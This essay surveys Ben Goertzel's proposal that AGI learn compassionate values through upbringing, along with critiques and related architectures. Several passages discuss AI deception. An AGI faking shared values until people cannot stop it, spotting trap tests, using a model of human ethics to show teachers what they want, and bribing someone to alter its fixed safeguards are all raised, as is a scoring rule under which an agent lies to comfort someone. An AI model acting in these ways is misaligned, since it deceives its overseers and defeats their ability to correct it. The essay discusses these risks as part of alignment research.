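# Ben Goertzel's view that AGI should learn compassionate values through experience

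## What Goertzel proposes and how the view developed

Ben Goertzel is an American AI researcher who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and reason across domains at about the human level or above, including in unfamiliar situations. He thinks an AGI should get its values roughly as a child does. Its designers would give it a leaning toward compassion, and people would then bring that leaning out by working alongside it as its abilities grow. The idea contributes to alignment, the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Alignment matters most for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because people may be unable to correct it once it is running.

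In a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel predicted AGI in about 2029 and a system well above human level within roughly a year of that. He immediately agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone, but he disputes that it probably would. He thinks the people who build and teach the first AGI have a good deal of influence over the outcome.

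Goertzel gave the fullest short statement of his proposal later in the same debate. He had compared alignment to raising children, and Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is there from birth. Goertzel granted that the capacity for it is inborn. A machine would therefore need a counterpart to that capacity before any upbringing could work, and he proposed building one into the design. The AGI should have motives at the core of its architecture and be equipped to try to understand itself and others. A next-word predictor with a thin layer of software that lets it take actions would not qualify. The AGI's goal system, which represents its goals, ranks them and lets them steer action, would include compassion and benefit to others among its top-level goals from the start. People would then raise the AGI by working with it on things that do some good in the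 world while it matures. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he named education, healthcare and science as the kinds of work he has in mind.

Goertzel told Shapira that with all this in place, getting to a compassionate AGI is "probably not that hard", by which he meant about as hard as other big engineering achievements, such as building a bridge. He saw funding it as a separate, political problem when companies want profit and governments want military advantage. He claims only that his approach improves the odds. He said a warm upbringing "often works out well" with children, and gave his own three grown-up children as examples. He did not present this as proof, and it is weak evidence about machines, since human children inherit a capacity that an AGI's designers would have to build. His group had also not yet put all the parts together. At the time of the debate, its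 experimental agent OmegaClaw, which joins a language model to symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code, still lacked the compassionate goal system, which Goertzel expected to add by the end of the summer.

### Friendly AI and beneficial AGI

Goertzel developed the view in a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would end humanity. Goertzel recounted in 2025 that Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's New York company, in 2000 and urged its staff, who were trying to build AGI alongside commercial products, to stop or at least think very hard about safety. Yudkowsky had his own constructive programme at the time, called "Friendly AI".

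Goertzel (2002) described that programme in *Thoughts on AI Morality*. A Friendly AI has one goal at the top of its goal system, roughly "be good to humans", and every other goal serves it. For example, the AI keeps itself running only because it reasons that this will let it be friendlier later. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could write Friendliness down as a set of rules. He expected people to teach it to the AI through interaction, and he wanted the AI kept off the internet until it had learned enough. The two men therefore agreed early on that an AGI would have to learn some of its morality from people, but they disagreed about what should be at the top of its goal system.

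In the 2000s Goertzel headed research at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He recalls that he and Yudkowsky tried to reconcile their positions there, without much success, and parted on friendly terms. Meanwhile he was building systems, first Novamente, then the open-source project OpenCog, and now its successor Hyperon. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET to provide AGI with computing infrastructure that no single owner controls. He writes about the values of AGI as someone who has had to decide what to put into a particular program, and his lists of values often come with remarks about memory limits and sensors.

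He also did more than anyone to popularise "artificial general intelligence" as the name of the field, through a 2005 book of that title and a long-running conference series. Several people had proposed the term independently between 1997 and 2002, according to Wood and Angelica (2024) in *From AGI to BGI*. Most people take AGI to mean a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human. Chace explains in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel's usage emphasises how far a machine can extend its inferences.

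"Beneficial AGI", or "beneficial general intelligence" (BGI), is a newer term than Friendly AI and a broader idea. The name caught on during the planning of a summit that Goertzel's circle held in Panama City in early 2024. Wood and Angelica extend it to the good of every sentient being, including minds that do not exist yet but could arise as AGI develops. Yudkowsky's Friendliness, as Goertzel described it, was about being good to humans. A beneficial AGI would also have obligations to animals and other AIs, a broader concern that dates back to Goertzel's first list of values.

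### The values, from 2002 to 2026

*Thoughts on AI Morality* starts from a distinction between basic and derived values. Goertzel observed that nearly all humans value human life, yet different cultures derive opposite rules about abortion and capital punishment from that value. Since humans differ this much despite sharing the same biology, he argued, it would be foolish to expect an AGI to arrive at the moral rules of the modern West by itself. He advised concentrating on the basic values and letting the AGI learn the derived ones.

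He wanted an AGI's basic values to include compassion, life, happiness, diversity, the creation of new patterns, the preservation of old patterns that have proved valuable, and the AGI's own health. "Pattern" here means more or less any structure or regularity, from a melody to a species. He included the AGI's health because his team found that prototypes had to treat using up all the memory as bad from the start, without deriving this from the welfare of the universe. In theory, self-preservation did not have to be a basic value, because a useful AGI would come to value itself for its usefulness.

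Goertzel deliberately left "Be good to humans" off the top of the list. He believed that minds settle into what he called a dual network, in which more abstract ideas sit higher up and control the more concrete ones beneath them, and he thought friendliness to humans was too concrete for the top. He predicted that an AGI that repeatedly rewrote itself would overturn any goal system that put concrete goals above abstract ones, though he based this on intuition and offered no proof. He proposed that people teach the AGI to be good to humans as a consequence of more general values.

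Goertzel called some of these values "Easy" and others "Hard". The Easy ones were abstract enough to measure mathematically, so programmers could build them into the system directly. Novamente had a component called the PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals. Its satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them, or preserved ones that had been valuable to it. Life and happiness were Hard. Programmers can't write code that rewards a system for making people happy if it has no concept of a happy person, and the system would have to form that concept through experience. Teachers would therefore repeatedly raise its pleasure directly when it was in the presence of living beings and happy people. This combination of programming and teaching was an early form of the 2026 proposal.

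In the 2002 plan, Goertzel called compassion "particularly critical" and the key to having future AGIs treat humans well. But he also held that the Easy values belonged higher in the hierarchy than the Hard ones and were more likely to survive self-modification. Compassion depends on recognising what others feel, so by his own reasoning it is a Hard value. He was therefore less sure that the value people would most need would survive. He gave the Hard values "at least a prayer of survival" and said that what would happen to the whole value system after many rounds of self-improvement was anybody's guess.

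Two years later, Goertzel had shortened the list. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) began with the principle of maximising happiness but found it inadequate, because the best possible universe might then be a single unending wave of bliss with no minds or lives left in it. He, therefore, added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, and called the result Joyous Growth. He acknowledged that a universe run on this principle would not be very likely to keep humans, who are far from maximally happy. To address this, he added a third value, choice, making the formula "Maximize happiness, growth and choice", or Voluntary Joyous Growth. Under this principle, sentient beings should be free to choose their own destiny, even an unhappy or stagnant one.

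The 2004 principle treats choice as one of three values to be weighed, never as an absolute right. Where two beings' wills conflict, it favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. Read literally, that offers people little protection against a superintelligence that can enjoy and create more than they can. Goertzel's later writing is more protective. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he counted the killing, enslavement or ruin of humanity as a catastrophe, however impressive the machines that replace it. He distinguished this from a slow transition in which people choose over generations to become something else. He admitted to mixed feelings about the view that a worthy enough successor would justify humanity's disappearance, but he gave consent far more weight than he had in 2004.

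The three-word formula has barely changed. Goertzel (2015) included joy and growth in a provisional list of top-level goals for OpenCog, though joy now meant the total pleasure that the system observes or estimates among sentient beings across the universe. In the abstract of a recent talk, published by the Lifeboat Foundation, he still wants AGI to advance "joy, growth, and choice".

Compassion and the relationship between the AGI and the people around it did become more prominent. *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, a 2007 paper by Bugaj and Goertzel, was an early step. It covers both how people should behave toward young AGIs and how they can pass on ethical principles to them. Bugaj and Goertzel wanted the AGI to encounter those principles in its own experience and in what it sees others do. The teacher, who in 2002 had been someone with access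 to a pleasure signal, was now also an example to the AGI and had obligations toward it. Goertzel later took part in work on "Loving AIs", and Integral Life carries an interview about that work under the heading of bringing unconditional love to AGI.

The word "beneficial" became prominent in Goertzel's writing with *A Beneficial AGI Manifesto*, published on 25 November 2023. In its subtitle, he said he was working to bring about beneficial general intelligence "sooner rather than later" and that the reader probably should be too. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) had already advised building advanced AGI soon in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, although they thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI. By 2025 he was calling for architectures that emphasise compassion and self-reflection, and for people to "raise our AGI mind children well enough". In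 2026 he explicitly put compassion at the top level of the goal system. Perhaps he no longer worries that it is too concrete for that position. In any case, the change is smaller than it looks, because compassion toward every sentient being is a more general value than friendliness toward one species.

### What he fixes in advance and what he leaves open

Goertzel wants designers to specify an AGI's architecture deliberately and to explicitly give it a compassionate goal system, rather than start with a blank machine and rely on treating it kindly. Shapira asked him whether he would be comfortable with a laboratory that had no selfish motives and simply pushed capabilities past the threshold of superintelligence. Goertzel said no, and explained why using the idea of an attractor basin from dynamical systems, a region of starting points that all lead to the same place. If there is a basin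 that leads to compassionate AGI, he thinks people should build their system well inside it rather than start near the edge and see what happens.

He rejects the more ambitious idea that anyone could write out human values completely beforehand and then lock them in. In 2002 he argued that a complex, self-organising mind might delete programmed moral rules or reinterpret the words in them. He later told Shapira that a superintelligence permanently fixed with the "2026 values" of one slice of human society would have bizarre ways of failing, and that fixing values permanently is probably not feasible anyway. He also thinks a complete specification is unnecessary. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* he asks only that an AGI never do terrible harm to people and that it be disposed to help them, which requires agreement on a relevant subset of human values. An AGI could meet these conditions even if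 it had alien tastes in art and metaphysics.

Goertzel leaves much of this to experiment. "Joy, growth and choice" can conflict, so it matters how much weight each one gets. In the 2015 post, he wrote that each OpenCog system would have its own weighting of the top-level goals, and that trials with early systems would largely determine even which goals belong on the list. He also wants the goal system to survive the AGI's rewriting of itself while its values keep developing, and these two aims are in tension. The earlier distinction between basic and derived values suggests how he can have both, with a few general commitments that persist while the AGI's understanding of what they require changes. But an AGI could then change its mind about what compassion requires and still sincerely say that compassion is its highest goal.

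## How an AGI would be taught values

Goertzel's plan is to rear an AI, teaching it values through interaction, example and shared work as its abilities grow. He explained why he expects this to work in a November 2015 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His central claim, which he called the Value Learning Thesis, is about an AI whose general intelligence rises to human level over some period, and it has two conditions. First, people must teach the AI some variety of human values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, both in the abstract and through real interactions with it. Second, the AI must have little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel thinks the AI will then "very likely" have those values when it reaches human level, acting in basic accordance with them and judging people's actions by them.

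Goertzel meant his claim about learning values through experience to apply to human children as well as to most realistic AGIs. A companion claim, the Value Evolution Thesis, covers what happens once an AGI starts improving itself.

### Why having values might be easier than faking them

Goertzel took the idea from Richard Loosemore, a critic of the usual stories about AI disaster. In one of these, which Gary Marcus told in the *New Yorker*, someone programs an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore replied that to become so capable, the computer must already have stacked blocks, turned off lights and written sonnets on request, which takes a good grasp of what people mean. If it knew that the drip contradicted everything people mean by happiness and went ahead anyway, it would be ignoring its own understanding. Loosemore argued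 that such a machine would do this everywhere, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks, and so would be too incompetent to be unstoppable.

Kaj Sotala had debated the point with Loosemore online. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) recalled that Loosemore had seemed to accuse people of assuming a kind of AI architecture that they knew they weren't assuming, but he eventually decided that the point was important. Goertzel said he didn't fully follow the reasoning, though he shared the intuition.

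Loosemore describes a machine that is trying to do what people ask. But a machine with other goals would also stack the blocks and write the sonnet, to keep people's trust. Goertzel therefore needed a separate reason to think that a well-taught AGI wouldn't be pretending.

Goertzel thinks a learner with limited resources will find it easier to hold human values than to fake them, because they are so complex. They consist of beliefs and judgments that depend on one another and on details of culture. Yudkowsky uses the same complexity to argue that an arbitrary mind would be unlikely to share them. Goertzel points out that a web of lies quickly gets complicated, and that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also cites mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we do something and when we see someone else do it. The brain saves effort by using the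 same machinery for its own activity and for simulating other people, and he thinks this works best when we share values with the people we simulate.

The weakness here is that an honest AGI and a dishonest one both have to learn what people value. The dishonest one needs only two more things, a goal of its own and enough sense to hide it. That may not be much to add, because "Behave as they would like until they can't stop you" is a short instruction, and the AGI could work out the rest from what it already knows about people.

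Goertzel's later work makes this problem worse. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models were very good at predicting what highly ethical people would do, despite having no morality of their own. It suggested giving an AGI such a model as a "brain lobe" for checking its plans. This would help an honest AGI act ethically, but an AGI that was only pretending to share its teachers' values could use the model equally well to find out what they wanted to see.

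The condition about spare computing power is also hard to maintain, since anyone who wants a more capable AGI will be tempted to give it more. Goertzel omits that condition from the abstract of the 2016 journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, where he calls the two theses "far from definitively proven". In the 2015 essay, he expected the Value Learning Thesis to hold better for some architectures than others, and wanted researchers to find out which and favour them.

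### What "genuine" means and how anyone could tell

Goertzel considers an AGI's adoption of human values genuine if it would be highly unlikely to abandon them even when it had a good opportunity to do so without any harm to itself. Correct behavior isn't enough to establish this, because its teachers may never have put it in such a situation. Two AGIs could behave identically for years even if one cares about people and the other behaves well only because it is being watched.

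The obvious test is to give the AGI a chance to misbehave, for example by letting it think that nobody could catch it in a lie, and see what it does. But an AGI clever enough to fake its values may well suspect a trap, so passing such tests is weaker evidence of good values as it gets smarter. Its teachers could also examine its mind directly. Goertzel and Pitt favoured designs that store much of their knowledge in an explicit form, so that AGIs could inspect one another's minds and correct one that was going wrong. OpenCog only partly does this, because it stores some knowledge as logical statements and some in a form closer to a neural network.

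Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, raises another doubt about sincerity. An AGI might be friendly to humans out of partisanship, without intending to promote the good. It could pass Goertzel's test as long as it considered humans to be on its side.

A small experiment gives some reason to doubt that experienced teachers could simply sense whether an AGI cares. In *Loving AI*, Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues (2017) reported a pilot study in Hong Kong with Sophia, a humanoid robot they had programmed to be especially loving. Ten people each spent 10 to 15 minutes with the robot, which talked to them about awareness and led them through meditation and relaxation exercises. They filled in questionnaires on love, mood and resilience before and after, and chest straps recorded their heartbeats throughout. The researchers also filmed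 the sessions so that independent coders could judge the participants' emotions.

In the preliminary results, participants reported more loving feelings afterwards, including toward robots, and a more pleasant mood. Their arousal didn't change, and their heart rates fell. The researchers called the results inconclusive. The study had no matched controls, so the robot's effect can't be separated from that of a few minutes' guided relaxation. One man later said he'd had a transcendent experience. During his session, Sophia had malfunctioned and said nothing for about eight minutes while he sat with his eyes closed.

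The pilot tested how people responded to the robot Sophia, but not whether Sophia had acquired any compassion. Its loving manner came from software its programmers had written for that purpose, including a feature that copied people's blinks. Most of the ten participants nevertheless said they knew it wasn't judging them and had no ulterior motives. This is mildly encouraging for rearing an AGI, because people may find it easy to be warm toward a young one, but it also suggests that they would be poor judges of whether it returned their warmth.

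### The stages of ethical development

At the first AGI conference in 2008, Bugaj and Goertzel presented a four-stage theory of how an AGI's ethics might mature. Goertzel and Pitt reproduced the stages in 2012. The theory combines the work of two psychologists, Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how people reason about justice, and Carol Gilligan, who emphasised empathy and personal relationships.

To illustrate the stages, imagine an AGI that helps on a hospital ward. A patient asks it whether her scan shows that her cancer has returned, and it has. (The example is invented and isn't Goertzel's.)

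A pre-ethical system has no consistent regard for anyone's rights, intentions or feelings, and its empathy is erratic. It might falsely tell a patient she is fine because that stops her crying. A lecture on patients' rights would be useless at this point. Goertzel and Pitt warn that an AGI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers can't connect abstract justice to anything it knows. Its teachers would have to react to what it did in real situations and explain their reactions. It would also have to see how the patient felt when she learned the truth.

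At the conventional stage, the system understands fairness and the Golden Rule and has a limited grasp of other minds. It knows that staff shouldn't lie to patients and that it wouldn't want its teachers to lie to it. But it may apply the rule mechanically and announce a patient's diagnosis in front of visitors. Its empathy works best with people like itself and in situations like those it has been through, so it needs wide experience. It also needs teachers who follow the rule. If it hears a doctor tell a comforting lie, what people have told it will conflict with what it has seen. Goertzel and Pitt think such a conflict can be useful if the AGI asks about it, because the answer may reveal a subtlety it had missed.

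To reach the mature stage, the system must deeply integrate reasoning and empathy. It can now explain why it shouldn't deceive the patient. She needs the truth to choose her treatment, and nobody can trust good news from staff who lie about bad news. By reasoning, it can also recognize when to resist its own sympathy, which pulls it toward a reassuring lie. But it can't infer from the principle that she is frightened, or that she would rather hear the news with her daughter there, so it also needs empathy. Its teachers can now usefully discuss abstract principles with it, because it has experience to test them against.

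In the final, enlightened stage, the system gives up moral certainty and judges each case with both reason and empathy. It has compassion for all sentient beings and is open to changing even its deepest ethical beliefs. It also knows that it won't always manage this and watches itself for lapses. Suppose another patient has dementia and asks every morning where her dead husband is. The truth would make her grieve again each day. An enlightened AGI might decide to answer evasively, while checking that it wasn't doing so just to get through its rounds faster. Its teachers would have trouble telling whether an AGI had broken the rule against deception out of compassion or for its own purposes, because it could give exactly the same explanation in either case.

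Goertzel and Pitt later expanded the requirements for maturity from two approaches to six, each based on a type of memory. In their view, an AGI should be able to recall similar cases, feel what others feel, reason about principles and act well out of habit. It should also notice when a situation has an ethical side and manage its own goals, for instance by asking whether an end justifies the means.

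The theory is based on human development, and machines may not follow the same order. Goertzel (2023) writes in *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well* that predicting people's moral judgments in everyday situations is "basically a solved problem" for language models. These models learned to discuss justice without any experience of sharing. An AGI that used one would begin with a lot of moral knowledge and very little moral experience, which Goertzel and Pitt wanted its teachers to avoid.

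### Nine recommendations

Goertzel and Pitt's advice on teaching is part of a list of nine ways to improve the odds of a friendly AGI:

1. Build an AGI that can acquire and combine all these kinds of ethical knowledge.
2. Give it rich ethical interaction and instruction suited to its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable, hierarchical goal system.
4. Keep the early stages of its self-improvement fairly slow, with a lot of human involvement.
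5. Link it closely to the "Global Brain", their term for people, computers and the internet as one information system.
6. Help people with very different views reach a real consensus.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

They wanted people to teach the AGI by every available means, including demonstration, stories, pointing things out and stating their intentions openly. They planned to start in a video game, where human players would teach an OpenCog character and it could watch them deal with other people and AGIs. The example people set matters a great deal on this view. Bugaj and Goertzel had argued in 2007 that an AGI that learns by imitation would be especially likely to pick up bad behaviour from its human companions. They worried about both violence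 and ordinary hypocrisy, and concluded that "it matters who creates and trains an AGI".

Goertzel and Pitt reasoned that an AGI is less likely to change in an unpredictable direction while rewriting itself if it stays in close contact with people and other AGIs. They noted that this is almost the opposite of "boxing", in which developers limit an AI's contact with the world. Their approach works only if the AGI has a strong built-in motive to consult others before it changes itself, and it would probably slow the AGI's progress. It also exposes more of the world to an AGI whose values are still unfinished.

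Goertzel and Pitt preferred open development, though they admitted they couldn't prove it was safer. They distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and pointed out that outsiders can find flaws in public code. They also considered secrecy unreliable, since leaders can be corrupted and members can defect. But a terrorist group could copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. Under their plan, the public would also help raise an AGI. Many people could train it in parallel through online worlds, and surveys of people's values could help set its top-level goals.

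This is hard to reconcile with the Value Learning Thesis, which requires reasonably consistent teaching, because thousands of strangers won't teach the same thing. Goertzel and Pitt proposed that people first work out a blend of their views in which each side can recognise the essentials of its own. Their model was the talks that helped to end apartheid in South Africa, where opponents explored possible futures together in detail. No one has done this on a global scale, and they called doing so a significant challenge.

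Cox, who builds on their paper, would teach the AGI to handle the disagreement. He wants its ethical education to centre on negotiation and conflict resolution, and he replaces the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule", which says to treat others as they would have you treat them. He grants that a skilled negotiator can still be an enemy, as the ancient Athenians were when they negotiated with the people of Melos by telling them that the strong take what they can.

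### Jobs and owners as part of the upbringing

An AGI would learn from its work as well as from its lessons. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that it "seems intuitive" that early work in healthcare, education, open science and art would incline an AGI toward compassion. A tutoring system succeeds when it understands what confuses a child and helps. An advertising system also learns to understand people, but it succeeds when they buy something, whether or not they are better off. A weapons system succeeds when it defeats people. An AGI would build up memories and habits that fit whichever job it did. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that OpenCog's early habits of attention would fade slowly and so protect good teaching from later corruption, though bad habits would presumably last just as long.

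No experiment supports the claim yet. The industry probably matters less than what the AGI is rewarded for. A hospital, for example, could reward its AGI for discharging patients quickly. Goertzel doesn't rule out commercial work, which he thinks can give an AGI practice in balancing its ethics against getting things done. He and his colleagues acknowledged that a company will always have mixed motives because it also works for its owners.

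This makes ownership important. The Hyperon paper rates a good outcome as less likely if a small group, such as the leadership of one nation or company, controls the first powerful AGIs. Goertzel told Shapira that he worries most about the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, when many people will try to use AGIs for their own ends. He would rather have varied groups in every country doing this than a few heads of state. Decentralized infrastructure could stop one owner from controlling an AGI's whole upbringing, but it can't ensure that many owners will raise their AGIs well.

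In a talk that the Hyperon paper quotes, Goertzel said that people mostly know what is right, and that our main ethical problem is "our tendency to prioritize self-interest or tribal interests over ethical considerations". He applied this to machines in his 2023 article on language models, suggesting that the main difficulty with early AGIs may be their creators' self-interest or tribal interests.

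If Goertzel is right that an AGI should learn values through experience, more moral instruction won't help much. The AGI would need practice doing the right thing despite drawbacks, including some for its owner. A hospital's AGI, for example, should learn to tell a patient about a mistake even when the hospital might be sued. Owners have little reason to teach this, which is a better argument for involving outsiders in raising an AGI than a general distrust of elites.

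In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, Goertzel (2015) predicted that an OpenCog system would absorb its teachers' values, without their inconsistencies, through many kinds of shared activity. He expected it to have less tribal bias than humans, because it didn't evolve in tribes, and to care more evenly about a starving child nearby and one far away. He said this supports only a "limited version" of the Value Learning Thesis, since the AGI's values would differ somewhat from any real person's. He also admitted that the values he expected it to reach were essentially his own. However, an AGI that learns from what people do will see plenty of favouritism, and would have to work out that this is a failing of its teachers rather than one of their values.

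### How far the comparison with children goes

Goertzel compares teaching an AGI to parenting partly to answer the argument that a mind picked at random would be unlikely to care about humans. He told Shapira that a random child wouldn't love him either, but that his children aren't random, because he raised them in a specific way. He added that someone could raise a child like an attack dog, and it might then turn on its owner. The comparison works well here because nobody plans to build a random mind, and it makes sense that how a learning mind is treated would affect it.

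The comparison with raising a child works less well as a reason for confidence because, as Goertzel conceded to Shapira, an AGI's designers would have to supply the capacity for compassion that children are born with. In earlier work, Goertzel and Pitt traced human empathy to bodily experiences such as a baby's contact with its parents and synchronized breathing, which a robot or a chat program has never had. They concluded that copying human motivation into a machine would be unlikely to give predictable results, and recommended a different kind of goal system. Since the AGI would have neither a child's body nor a child's motives, the success of ordinary parenting is little evidence of how it would turn out.

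Children also grow up to live among equals, so even an adult who was raised badly has to deal with neighbours, employers and the police. Goertzel and Pitt worried that a human who could outwit everyone else would not be bound by a social contract, and so might drop ethics in favour of personal wants. An AGI that far surpassed its teachers would be in that position, which parents have never had to prepare a child for.

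An AGI's teachers have an advantage over parents because they can start again. Goertzel says his group already reins in, reboots and realigns experimental agents that misbehave. These agents, however, aren't intelligent enough to resist. The teachers would also have to notice that something had gone wrong, and an AGI that was faking its values would give them no obvious sign.

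## How a compassionate goal system would work and last

Teaching can only shape an AGI's conduct if some part of the AGI turns what it has learned into choices. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose a design for that part in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*. The design combines two earlier frameworks, OpenPsi and MetaMo, and is intended for agents that act mainly by talking.

OpenPsi descends from MicroPsi, the AI researcher Joscha Bach's model of motivation. It gives an agent needs that become more pressing the further they are from being met, as hunger does in an animal. The needs in the new version suit a conversation, and include being competent, reducing uncertainty and caring for the other person. They determine what the agent pursues, while six settings called modulators, such as arousal and focus, shape how it acts.

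MetaMo surrounds all this and limits how abruptly the agent's motives can change. Its two competing "overgoals" are individuation, which favours staying coherent and within safety limits, and transcendence, which favours exploring and growing.

### From a message to a reply

Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate the design with CompanionAgent, which guides people through meditation and reflection. A student opens a session in distress, and the agent goes through ten stages:

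1. Perception. The agent picks out the signs of distress and recalls the student's recent sessions.
2. Need estimation. It compares each need with a target range. Nurturing, closeness to the student and competence now fall short. Legitimacy, the need to stay within ethical and safety limits, is fine.
3. Cognitive modulation. These gaps automatically set its style of thinking. Its arousal rises, its tone warms and its attention turns outward to the student.
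4. Feeling. It summarises its needs and settings in a readable label, here "concern".
5. Appraisal. In that frame of mind, it interprets the situation as a distressed person who is open to emotional contact.
6. Candidate generation. It lists possible acts, including empathising, guiding the student's breathing, staying silent and suggesting other sources of help.
7. Scoring and selection. A fast process favours empathising. A slower one, which weighs all the goals, favours empathising and then guiding the student's breathing. The agent blends the two preferences and chooses to do both.
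8. Action. Only now does it put the chosen act into words.
9. Evaluation and learning. The student responds well. The agent compares the effect on its needs with what it expected, and becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations.
10. Governor blending. MetaMo moves the agent's motives only part of the way toward their new state, so one conversation can't transform them.

CompanionAgent's compassion comes from its need to nurture, one of its eight goals, which means caring for the student and reducing the student's suffering. The agent tries to keep that need within a range rather than maximise it, because Mikeda and Goertzel don't want a "pathological caretaker". Compassion has a smaller role here than in the plan Goertzel described to Shapira, where it was one of the top-level goals. ResearchAgent, which searches literature and checks proofs, doesn't have nurturing among its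 goals. Whoever builds an agent on this architecture therefore has to decide whether to make it compassionate, and how much.

The rule for scoring acts could also undercut that decision. For each possible act *a*, the agent calculates

Score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (Πⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) · Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

Here *w* is the weight of a goal, the *C*s are the *p* considerations in the act's favour under that goal, and the *D*s are objections to the act. Multiplying the considerations and taking the root stops one strong consideration from hiding a weak one. An objection of 1 reduces the goal's contribution to zero, so Mikeda and Goertzel expect serious objections, especially on safety, to act as something like a veto.

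But the rule then adds up the goals' weighted scores, so an objection under legitimacy removes only legitimacy's contribution to the total. Suppose nurturing has a weight of 0.7 and legitimacy 0.3 (the numbers are invented). A comforting lie scores 0.9 on nurturing and 0 on legitimacy, for a total of 0.63. A painful truth scores 0.4 on nurturing and 1 on legitimacy, for a total of 0.58, so the agent lies. Designers could fix this by making a serious objection count against the whole act. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they haven't fully formalised how the agent would represent values and legitimacy.

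Mikeda and Goertzel present the architecture as a synthesis of ideas and say that it isn't a complete implemented system. The distressed student is an illustration, and they report no measurements, so there is no evidence yet that an agent with a nurturing need would treat people better than one without. Some of the software exists, and *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a page on the Hyperon forum, links to code and documentation for MetaMo. Mikeda and Goertzel also worry that a system could learn to pretend to comply while pursuing something else, so they propose keeping records of its motives and acts that people can audit.

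### Whom the compassion covers

CompanionAgent has one student to care about, but in Goertzel's larger plan an AGI would have compassion for all sentient beings. These might one day include very many AIs. If those AIs could enjoy life more than people can, a compassionate AGI might put their interests ahead of people's.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, raises this kind of worry in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest total wellbeing, and its influence inside AI companies. If AIs could get more pleasure than people from the same amount of electricity, the theory would favour giving the AIs all the resources. He cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

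Hendrycks thinks utilitarians could be dangerous even if they don't want human extinction. He imagines the public voting to limit the power of AIs. Some utilitarians might then release AIs capable of taking control, because they thought permanent human rule would prevent too much future wellbeing. He doesn't discuss Goertzel, and one can have compassion for every sentient being without adding up their pleasure.

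Still, Goertzel's "joy, growth and choice" is closer to the views Hendrycks criticises than the word "compassion" suggests. Joy, as the total pleasure of all sentient beings, is nearly what a total utilitarian wants to maximise. Growth resembles the aim of accelerationists, a second group Hendrycks criticises. He says they want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use, and can also conclude that AIs should replace people. Choice is therefore the only one of Goertzel's three values left to protect humans.

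Choice would let people refuse to be replaced, even by happier beings. But if an AGI treats choice as another quantity to add up, the wishes of a trillion AIs that want the Earth's resources will outweigh those of eight billion people who want to keep them. Choice reliably protects people only if it sets a limit that nobody may take their lives or their future without their consent, however much others would gain. Goertzel's later emphasis on consent moves toward such a limit, but the three-word formula doesn't contain one.

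The 2026 architecture helps a little, because an agent that keeps its needs within a range has no obvious reason to fill galaxies with blissful minds. But the range doesn't determine who comes first when there isn't enough for everyone.

Hendrycks's own suggestion is "Eigenism", which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to you. Under it, a parent may put her own child before a stranger, and humanity needn't give way to AIs. This makes sense for people deciding what to build, but it could backfire as a value for the AGI itself, because the minds most closely connected to an AGI might be copies of it.

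### Keeping goals through self-modification

An AGI that can rewrite itself could also rewrite its compassion. Goertzel claims that a well-taught AGI will adopt human values, and his companion Value Evolution Thesis holds that if an AGI starts with human-like values and improves itself, its values will end up roughly like those of self-improving humans.

Even if the thesis is true, it implies only that a well-taught AGI would be about as safe as vastly enhanced people, and nobody knows how safe they would be. People who had made themselves a thousand times more intelligent might stop caring about ordinary humans, and an AGI that did the same would still be consistent with the thesis.

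GOLEM, a design Goertzel published in 2014, has the stricter aim of a system that either keeps pursuing its original goals or stops acting. One component searches for better versions of the AGI's program, another predicts what each version would lead to, and a third scores those predictions against the original goals. The system switches to a new program only if that program scores better than the current one. In the conservative form of the design, the AGI can't rewrite the outer machinery that judges new programs. GOLEM therefore depends on accurate predictions, well-stated goals and the AGI being unable to alter that machinery.

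Goertzel later became doubtful about making any part of an AGI unchangeable. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) argued that a system with some fixed parts and many adaptable ones will often find ways around the fixed ones. For instance, it might bribe someone to change them. He was equally sceptical of guardrails and of appointing one AI as another's guardian. He wanted the AGI itself to care about managing its goals sensibly, which is the purpose of a metagoal (a goal about goals).

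One type of metagoal aims for goal stability. Let *G(t)* be the AGI's goals at time *t*, and let *d* measure how different two sets of goals are. The AGI tries to modify itself so that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < r · d(G(t), G(t−N)), where r < 1

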